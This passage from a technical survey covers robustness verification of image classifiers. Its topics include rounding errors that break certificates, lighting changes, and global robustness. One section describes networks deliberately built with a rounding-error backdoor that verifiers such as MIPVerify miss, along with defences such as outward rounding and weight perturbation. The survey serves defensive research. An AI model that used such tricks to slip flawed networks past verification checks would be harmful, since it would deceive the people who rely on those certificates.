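Jia and Rinard repeated this for five implementations of convolution, each with its own rounding errors. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Seven of the 16 MNIST successes came from an implementation using the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others.

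Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these counts do not estimate how often a certificate fails on a normal test image. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose enough to fall below zero before the true smallest margin does, which gives some accidental protection against rounding errors.

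This protection fails if an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified as robust, then found counterexamples for all five implementations. They also point out that the rounding analysis in sound tools covers convolutions computed as ordinary sums of products, and would have to be extended to cover algorithms such as Winograd.

### Networks that hide a backdoor

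Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network whose behaviour depends on a single large rounding error. One neuron computes the sum of ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge number. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If a solver adds the 1 before subtracting ω, rounding removes it and the result is 0. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, this can happen at ω = 2^54, about 18 quadrillion.

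MIPVerify missed the counterexamples at all 8,500 settings tested, with each of three solvers. Spreading ω over 20 or 50 layers made the weights look less suspicious. At ω = 2^54, they averaged about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. The attack still worked against all three solvers in at least 92% of cases at this value, and in every case at larger values.

The researchers then used the neuron as a switch in an MNIST classifier. Whenever the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the classifier adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the ball of radius 0.1 around each image contains images that trigger the switch. The network is therefore not robust on any test digit, but MIPVerify reported failures on only 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

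Brightening cannot trigger this switch, because S(x, δ) leaves black pixels unchanged. To defeat a brightening certificate, an attacker would need a trigger among the nearly white pixels.

The error was in the verifier's calculations. Outward rounding would have enclosed the neuron's output in [0, 4] at ω = 2^54, which includes the true value of 1. Zombori and colleagues suggest a simpler defence against this particular attack, randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion so that the two huge weights no longer cancel. In about half the cases, the switch then stays off permanently. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor on 98.3% of the test digits. The defence did not affect the original classifier's accuracy of 98.11%, but the certificate has to refer to the changed weights.

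Outward rounding alone does not stop an attack on the environment in which the network runs. Murray describes backdoors by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) that are triggered by the order of additions or the numerical precision instead of by a pixel. A network with such a backdoor may behave correctly in the form the verifier analyses but differently on the machine that runs it. To rule this out, a certificate would have to cover every order and precision the machine might use.

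*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines the more direct approach of verifying the network's program code. The code contains many details, such as number types and optimisations, that the usual file formats for exchanging networks leave out. In one of the paper's examples, the activation function SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. According to Murray, the paper's benchmark includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and current program verifiers solve few of its problems.

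### A margin large enough to absorb the rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that allowing for rounding error guarantees nothing by itself, whether by accepting a proof only if the margin exceeds some small threshold or by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. This is because an attacker can build a network that multiplies its scores, including their rounding errors, by ten million.

The threshold has to come from a proven bound on the rounding error. If rounding changes no score by more than E anywhere in the region, a proved margin above 2E is enough. A designer can also restrict a network's weights and activations to widely spaced values. If the possible exact results lie more than 2E apart, rounding the computed result to the nearest one removes the error.

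Murray applies the idea of a proven threshold to certificates for Euclidean balls, which limit the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. The certifier computes a constant L such that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. It accepts an image if

margin(x) > L · ε + E

where ε is the radius and E bounds the effect of rounding on the comparison, both at x and across the ball. For example, with L = 2 and ε = 0.3, a margin of 0.7 is enough if E is 0.05, but not if E is 0.2. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof-checking system, though not the Python program that implements it.

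Murray tampered with a 32-bit MNIST classifier, which had been trained for robustness and was 98.40% accurate, by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. Near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the calculation loses small differences that the later subtraction cannot restore. Accuracy fell only to 98.33%, and the formally verified certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3.

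Murray searched these balls for 8-bit images that the running network labels differently. The search found none for the original network but refuted 24 of the tampered network's certificates, and more may be false. The certifier that accounts for rounding certifies no digits on the tampered network at this radius. On the original, it certifies 95.50% of the digits, compared with 95.74% in exact arithmetic.

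Some of these certificates also cover brightening. At δ = 0.025, brightening raises each eligible pixel by at most 0.025, so an image with up to 144 eligible pixels changes by a Euclidean distance of at most √144 · 0.025 = 0.3. For such an image, a certificate at radius 0.3 covers every brightened version and accounts for 32-bit rounding.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to overturn many certificates for an ordinary digit network in 32-bit arithmetic. It could still affect individual brightening proofs with very small margins. Gehr and colleagues report how many properties AI2 proved, but not the margins. Mismatched preprocessing is probably a greater risk. Dividing pixel values by 256 instead of 255 changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.002, which is tens of thousands of times larger than a single 32-bit rounding error at that brightness.

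A certificate that ignores rounding offers little protection if the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive. Good test accuracy does not show that the network is safe, since the networks of Murray and of Zombori and colleagues both have it.

A verifier can also lose many of its proofs when it accounts for rounding. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on smaller L∞ regions. Its 32-bit analysis certified 90.46% of the MNIST digits, compared with 97.09% in exact arithmetic. On each of four other datasets, it certified at most 0.02% of the images. With 16-bit numbers, which round far more coarsely, neither Murray's certifier nor a version of GPUPoly adjusted for that format could certify any images.

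## What a certificate says about real changes of lighting

Even a certificate that allows for rounding covers only the images in its region. A brightening certificate therefore protects against a change of lighting only if that change produces an image in S(x, δ). A simple model of lighting is enough to check this:

x′_i = clip(c·x_i + b) for every pixel i

The contrast c multiplies every pixel value and the brightness b shifts it. The function clip turns results below 0 into 0 and results above 1 into 1, because a stored image cannot hold values outside that range. With c = 1 and b = 0, the image stays the same.

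### Testing the lighting model against S(x, δ)

Three typical pixels of a digit are a black background pixel (0), a grey pixel at the edge of the stroke (0.5) and a pixel in the stroke itself (0.95).

| Change | New pixel values | Smallest δ for which S(x, δ) contains the image | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.05 | (0.05, 0.55, 1) | 1 | 0.05 |
| c = 1.05 | (0, 0.525, 0.9975) | 0.5 | 0.0475 |
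| b = −0.05 | (0, 0.45, 0.9) | none | 0.05 |
| c = 0.95 | (0, 0.475, 0.9025) | none | 0.0475 |
| b = 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

As the comparison with DeepXplore showed, a certificate covers an upward shift in brightness only at δ = 1, because the shift brightens the black background, and it never covers dimming. Multiplying contrast by 1.05 leaves black pixels unchanged but brightens the edge pixel, so a certificate would cover this change only if δ were at least 0.5, almost six times the largest bound AI2 tested.

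The same problem arises for almost any digit. Suppose an image has two pixels with different values u and v, both above 0 and below the threshold 1 − δ. Every image in S(x, δ) keeps both values, so a lighting change that stays in the region must satisfy

c·u + b = u and c·v + b = v

Clipping plays no part here, since neither result is 0 or 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives c = 1, and then b = 0. The only lighting change in the region is no change at all. MNIST digits have many greys along their edges, so this applies to practically all of them. (If the program rounds to whole grey levels, some changes of about one level can also fit.)

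The L∞ ball does better. The model changes a pixel by at most the larger of |b| and |c − 1 + b|, and clipping never increases the change. The ball of radius 0.05 therefore contains the first four images in the table. The AD-CERT network of Melis and colleagues has certificates at radius 0.3 for 93.98% of the test digits. These certificates cover every brightness shift of up to 0.3 in either direction, and every contrast between 0.7 and 1.3 without a shift.

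Larger balls soon become useless. At radius 0.5, the ball around any digit contains the image in which every pixel is 0.5, so no network can be both robust and correct on two different digits. Yet a digit with b = 0.5 is a white stroke on a grey background, which a person can easily read. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) gives a similar example. Its brightened digit is 17.16 from the original and a noisy version of the same digit is 16.02 from it, on a scale the paper does not explain. Any ball around the original that contains the brightened digit therefore also contains the noisy one, which is harder to recognise.

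### Partial light and shadows

S(x, δ) does have one advantage over a single shift for the whole image. It contains images in which the left half of a stroke whitens and the right half stays the same. Gehr and colleagues had this kind of uneven change in mind when they gave the example of a shadow.

Light that falls on the left half of an image changes the grey edges there, but S(x, δ) keeps those edges fixed. The argument with two greys also applies to the lit part on its own, so the region excludes partial lighting changes for the same reason it excludes global ones.

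Shadows on paper fit even less well, because MNIST images show dark ink as white. If x is the stored value, the brightness of the paper or ink is 1 − x. A shadow that dims the page by 5% gives

x′ = 1 − 0.95·(1 − x) = 0.95x + 0.05

The three pixels become 0.05, 0.525 and 0.9525. The shadow raises the background most and the stroke hardly at all, whereas S(x, δ) allows only nearly white stroke pixels to rise.

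AI2 could still handle such shadows, since it accepts any zonotope as an input region. If the shadow's strength can vary independently at each pixel between 0 and 5%, the region is a box in which each pixel ranges from x_i to x_i + 0.05·(1 − x_i). If a shadow of uniform strength covers the left half, one noise symbol is enough for all the pixels there. If the position of the shadow's edge is unknown, AI2 would need a separate proof for each possible position, or a larger region that covers them all.

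### One noise symbol for the whole image

A proof about brightness can use the same idea. If b lies between 0 and 0.2, we can write it as 0.1 + 0.1·e. Adding b to every pixel then uses the same noise symbol e throughout the image, so the images form a line segment before clipping, as in the earlier example of joint brightening.

Clipping consists of two ReLUs:

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

A verifier can therefore treat it as an extra layer in front of the network. For a small made-up example, let s be a stroke pixel with the value 0.95 and p a background pixel with the value 0, and let the margin be

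s − p − 0.6

The original margin is 0.35. At b = 0.2, the stroke pixel has reached 1 and the background pixel is at 0.2, so the margin is 0.2, its smallest value in the range.

With the shared symbol, p is 0.1 + 0.1·e. The unclipped stroke pixel is 1.05 + 0.1·e, so the input to its second ReLU is 0.05 + 0.1·e, which lies between −0.05 and 0.15. The DeepZ rule of Singh and colleagues encloses the output of that ReLU in 0.05625 + 0.075·e + 0.01875·e′, where e′ is a new symbol. Subtracting this from the unclipped value gives

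s = 0.99375 + 0.025·e − 0.01875·e′

and the margin is 0.29375 − 0.075·e − 0.01875·e′. Its minimum is exactly 0.2.

| Region and method | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| S(x, 0.085) | 0.35 |
| Shift from 0 to 0.2, one shared symbol | 0.20 |
| Shift from 0 to 0.2, boxes | 0.15 |
| L∞ ball of radius 0.2 | −0.05 |

The ball contains a genuine counterexample in which the stroke darkens while the background brightens, but no shift of the whole image can produce it. The brightening region, by contrast, leaves out some uniform shifts that cause misclassification. As long as p is black, the region's margin stays at 0.35 for every δ below 1, although a uniform shift above 0.4 makes the classifier fail.

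If b can also be negative, clipping adds an unstable ReLU for every black pixel. Since all black pixels follow the same formula, they can share one ReLU and one new symbol. An 8-bit image needs at most 256 such formulas, one per grey level.

Contrast can be handled in much the same way. For a fixed image, c·x_i + b is linear in the contrast c and the brightness shift b, so two noise symbols describe both changes before clipping. The analysis is harder if the pixels also vary, because c·x_i is then a product of two unknowns.

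### Testing every stored image

A single brightness shift can be checked even more simply, by testing every possible value. An 8-bit image has whole-number grey levels, so only the 511 whole-number shifts from −255 to 255 can produce different images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tests them all with a tool called VeriVis, which needs no access to the network's weights. If none of the shifts causes a failure, that is a proof for that image.

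Checking contrast takes more runs than checking brightness. As the multiplier varies, the image changes only where some grey level n moves to another level m, so Pei and colleagues need to test at most 256 · 256 = 65,536 multipliers. In their experiments, they limited shifts to ±100 and multipliers to between 0.5 and 2, which left at most 200 shifts and 32,512 multipliers. On VGG-19, a large network for photographs, the brightness check took 5 seconds per image and the contrast check took 225 seconds.

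VeriVis checked 200 brightness shifts on ten photographs for each of six such networks. On average, 22 to 43 of the 200 shifts violated the required property, depending on the network. The failures followed no obvious pattern along the range, so testing only the darkest and brightest images could miss them. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based search.

The method carries over directly to digits. Checking all 511 shifts for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images takes about five million runs of a small network. The method also accounts for rounding errors because it runs the actual program, provided that the program calculates the same way during the check and in use.

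Combining 200 shifts with 32,512 multipliers gives about 6.5 million cases per image, which is still few enough to test one by one on a small network. Independent changes to dozens of pixels, as in the brightening region of the 8, give too many cases to test this way. Abstract interpretation is therefore unnecessary for plain brightness shifts of stored images, but useful when many pixels can also change independently.

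### Proofs for continuous brightness and contrast

Kouvaros and Lomuscio treat contrast and brightness as continuous unknowns. Their tool, Venus, encodes the lighting formula and the network as constraints for a mixed-integer solver, with one binary variable for each ReLU. As with Reluplex, any solution is a counterexample, here a lighting change that alters the label.

The verifier Venus checked a convolutional MNIST network with 1,481 nodes on 100 digits that the network classifies correctly. For the smallest lighting change, Venus settled all 100 cases within the 200-second limit but found only two digits robust. This is surprisingly few for a network with 93% accuracy, because the change seems tiny. Its two ranges are 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.99 to 1.01, which would naturally mean a small brightness shift and a contrast close to 1.

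However, the paper does not label the ranges in its results, and elsewhere it lists contrast first. If the ranges follow that order, a contrast of about 0.02 and a brightness of about 1 produce almost uniformly white images, which no classifier could be expected to read. The result is therefore weak evidence that small lighting changes fool digit classifiers.

A larger study, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), examined a prototype network from Airbus that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people in front of a taxiing plane. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs, takes 32×32 greyscale images, and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

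To model brightness, Elboher and colleagues added one input neuron that feeds the same value b into every pixel. Any verifier that handles L∞ balls can then bound b as if it were an ordinary pixel. For contrast, they used a single input c and moved every pixel towards or away from a fixed mean value of 0.2585:

x′_i = 0.2585 + c·(x_i − 0.2585)

Marabou, a complete verifier, gave the following results. "Noise" means an L∞ ball.

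| Change | Images | Proved robust | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to ±0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 |
| Brightness up to ±0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 |
| Noise up to ±0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 |
| Noise up to ±0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 |
| Contrast from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 |
| Contrast from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 |
| Contrast from 0.1 to 1.9 | 1,145 | 241 | 901 |

At a limit of 0.1, the same network is provably robust to brightness changes on 98% of the images but to noise on only 1%. Most of this gap comes from actual misclassifications, since Marabou found counterexamples for 76% of the images under noise. The noise ball around an image contains its brightness shifts, so a network can withstand those shifts and still misclassify other images in the ball.

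The brightness results leave out 48 images for which the analysis took more than 80 hours. If these count as failures, along with the images that the network misclassifies before any brightening, the network's certified accuracy for shifts up to 0.5 is 71%.

Proving robustness to noise and brightness changes together is harder still. With noise of 0.05, allowing brightness to vary by up to 0.5 as well reduced the number of proofs from 235 to 52. A proof for one pair of limits also covers all smaller limits, and a counterexample also rules out a proof for all larger ones. Elboher and colleagues used this to settle 59% of the combinations without running the verifier.

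Neither study includes clipping in its formula. For a pixel of 0.95 and a shift of 0.5, the formula gives 1.45, while a camera would store 1. A proof for the unclipped image does not apply to the clipped one. Omitting clipping probably matters little at a shift of 0.1, but the result for 0.5 is weaker evidence about real cameras than it seems. Using the ReLU formula for clipping would make the proof cover clipped images, but it would also add unstable ReLUs.

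### Lighting together with movement

When a camera moves, an object's position often changes along with the light. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) use a tool named DeepG to certify neural networks against combinations of rotation, scaling, shearing, and changes in contrast and brightness.

Rotation is the difficult part. A rotated pixel usually falls between pixels of the original image, and the program mixes the values of its neighbours. The result is a curved function of the angle, so no zonotope with one symbol for the angle describes it exactly. DeepG instead encloses each pixel between two linear bounds, and finds the lower one in three steps:

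1. It samples some angles and computes the pixel value at each.
2. It finds the line that stays below all the samples and as close to them as possible.
3. It calculates how far the curve could dip below this line between the samples, and lowers the line by that much.

In one example, DeepG uses samples to find the line 1.07 − 0.90φ for angles φ between 0 and π/4. The curve might dip as much as 0.08 below this line, and DeepG subtracts another 0.02 for the tolerance of its search, so the sound lower bound is 0.97 − 0.90φ. DeepG finds the upper bound the same way, and DeepPoly then uses both bounds as its starting region.

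On an MNIST network with 9,618 neurons, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Intervals, the earlier method, certified 7.1%. For a combination of 5% scaling, 5 degrees of rotation, 5% contrast and a brightness shift of 0.01, DeepG certified 34% and intervals certified none. An attack with 100 random images per digit found no failures, so the share of digits that are robust to this combination may be far higher than 34%.

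The brightness changes are very small. A shift of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels. In another test, DeepG certified 72% of the digits, but for a shift of at most 0.001, which is too small to change any stored grey level on its own. These results are mainly evidence about movement, although they show that one proof can cover both movement and lighting.

### How defended networks cope with brighter digits

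A proof covers only changes defined by a formula. Tests can try many other changes, but they guarantee nothing about untested images. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits, including brightness, fog, blur, rotation and stripes. They chose the strength of each to make networks less accurate while keeping the digits readable. They published 16 more corruptions separately, including contrast.

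The comparison was between an ordinary convolutional network and three networks trained to resist small attacks. Two of those three were trained on images attacked with projected gradient descent, and the third on attacks by a generative network.

| Network | Clean | Brightness | Fog | Impulse noise | Rotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.22% | 97.32% | 91.68% | 95.20% | 93.73% | 56.33% |
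| Defended, first | 98.40% | 44.64% | 65.21% | 57.47% | 91.51% | 53.75% |
| Defended, second | 98.45% | 10.36% | 50.08% | 55.72% | 91.45% | 60.36% |
| Defended, third | 98.93% | 31.03% | 62.31% | 50.26% | 92.52% | 58.88% |

The ordinary network loses less than two percentage points of accuracy on brighter digits, while the defended networks lose more than half their accuracy. The second defended network is barely more accurate than a program that gives every image the same label.

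Mu and Gilmer cite an explanation from earlier work. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a network can resist small changes by treating everything below about 0.5 as black and everything above as white. If each pixel moves by at most 0.3, black and white pixels stay on their own sides of the threshold. But a shift of 0.6 lifts the entire background over the threshold, so the digit disappears.

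The other results fit this explanation. The first defended network does worse than the ordinary one mainly on brightness, impulse noise, stripes and fog, all of which can make background pixels bright. These four account for 82% of its net loss of accuracy across the 15 corruptions. The two networks are nearly equal on rotation and blur, and the defended one is better on images reduced to their outlines, with 80% accuracy against 67%.

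These results don't contradict a certificate, because a certificate at radius 0.3 doesn't cover a shift of 0.6. They do show that increasing robustness to small changes can reduce robustness to larger ones that people hardly notice.

The networks in this comparison were defended but not certified. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also tests a network trained with a certified defence by Wong and colleagues. It reports that regular adversarial training severely lowers accuracy on some corruptions and brings no significant gain overall, while training on suitable random noise clearly helps.

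*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tests classifiers certified by randomized smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, which gives a statistical guarantee that the label stays the same within a Euclidean ball around the image. At the same noise level, classifiers trained with seven different methods had accuracies from 63.1% to 98.1% on the brighter digits. The paper's own training method has the best average certified radius across all the corruptions, but its accuracy on brightness is only 64.5%. A certified classifier can therefore handle brightness changes well, but a certificate for small perturbations does not guarantee that it will.

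Training a network on brighter digits is an easy way to make it classify them accurately. After Mu and Gilmer trained their ordinary network further on brighter digits, it classified 99.33% of them correctly. When they trained it on the other 30 corruptions instead, its accuracy on brighter digits was 94.99%, lower than with no extra training. A developer who expects changes of lighting should therefore include them in training and then prove that the network is robust to them.

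### What a local certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only one image and a specified set of changes to it, so an 8 in someone else's handwriting needs its own proof. Certified accuracy estimates what fraction of new digits from the same source a verifier could certify, but the estimate is unreliable if the new writers differ from those who contributed to MNIST.

If a developer runs the verifier on each new image as it arrives, a certificate for a brightened image does not show that the original would get the same label. Suppose a stroke pixel was 0.95 in the original and is 1 in the received image. The region around the received image contains only images that are at least as bright, so it excludes the original. The L∞ ball does not have this problem, because if the received image lies within ε of the original, the original also lies within ε of the received image.

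A certificate can also prove that a wrong label stays the same, as with the 4 misread as a 9. Requiring the certified label to be correct rules this out for test images, but the correct label of a new image is unknown.

Rotation, translation and blur each need a region of their own. Robustness to pixel noise helps only a little with movement, as Balunović and colleagues found for translations of up to two pixels in each direction:

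| Training | Random attack succeeded | DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Attacked images from an L∞ ball | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Randomly translated images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Both | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training on attacked images alone barely reduced the number of failures, but training on both attacked and translated images raised the certified share by 30 percentage points, probably because the network then tolerates the loose bounds that DeepG puts around each pixel.

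Many kinds of blur have few settings, so VeriVis can test every setting. Pei and colleagues applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to 100,000 photographs. MobileNet, a network that is about 71% accurate on the originals, passed at every filter size on only 28.5% of the photographs.

### Robustness for every input at once

Global robustness does not depend on particular test images. No useful classifier can satisfy its obvious definition, which requires any two inputs that differ by at most ε to receive the same label. Wherever the label changes from 4 to 9, two almost identical images on opposite sides of the boundary receive different labels.

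*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* defines global robustness using the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. The asymmetric version requires that if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ, every input within ε of x gets the same label. The symmetric version requires the same label only if the confidence is above τ at both inputs. The symmetric version is enough if the program using the network passes uncertain cases on to a person.

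A classifier with one input t shows the difference. Let label A have the score t and label B the score 0. The classifier predicts A with at least 0.75 confidence when t is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, and B with at least 0.75 confidence when t is at most −ln 3. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because t = 1.1 gives a confident A, while t = −0.4, only 1.5 away, gives an uncertain B.

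Proving either version means comparing two runs of the network for all possible pairs of inputs. Two separate zonotopes would lose the connection between the runs, so the paper's tool, TwoSafe, gives them a shared noise symbol. For a pixel between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the two inputs are

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e₁ + 0.05·e₂
y = 0.5 + 0.45·e₁ + 0.05·e₃

The shared symbol e₁ moves both inputs across the range, while e₂ and e₃ let them differ by at most 0.1. Together, the symbols describe exactly the pairs of inputs that the property covers. A third zonotope tracks the difference between the two runs through every layer. If a case is inconclusive, the tool splits the range of one symbol and repeats the analysis.

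The difference zonotope can make the analysis much more precise. In one example, two identical networks receive the same input. Enclosing an unstable ReLU separately in each network allows their outputs to differ by up to 1, while tracking the difference directly gives exactly 0.

Even so, global proofs are limited to much smaller networks than local ones. The previous method had only been tested on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handles a network that recognises human activities from sensor data and has 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs, while AI2's convolutional MNIST network has about 12,400 ReLUs.

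For the activity network, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6 in 1.4 seconds. At ε = 0.01, it proved the symmetric property for τ = 0.9 in 11 seconds, found a counterexample for τ = 0.6, and timed out after two hours for values of τ in between. The inputs range from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 corresponds to little more than one of MNIST's 255 grey steps, whereas AI2's largest brightening bound allows a rise of 21 steps.

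A global proof at ε = 0.085 would cover AI2's brightening regions around every confidently classified digit, including digits not yet written. It would not cover a brightness shift of 0.2. It also would not show that the network's labels are correct, since a network that confidently classifies every image as a 7 is globally robust for every ε.
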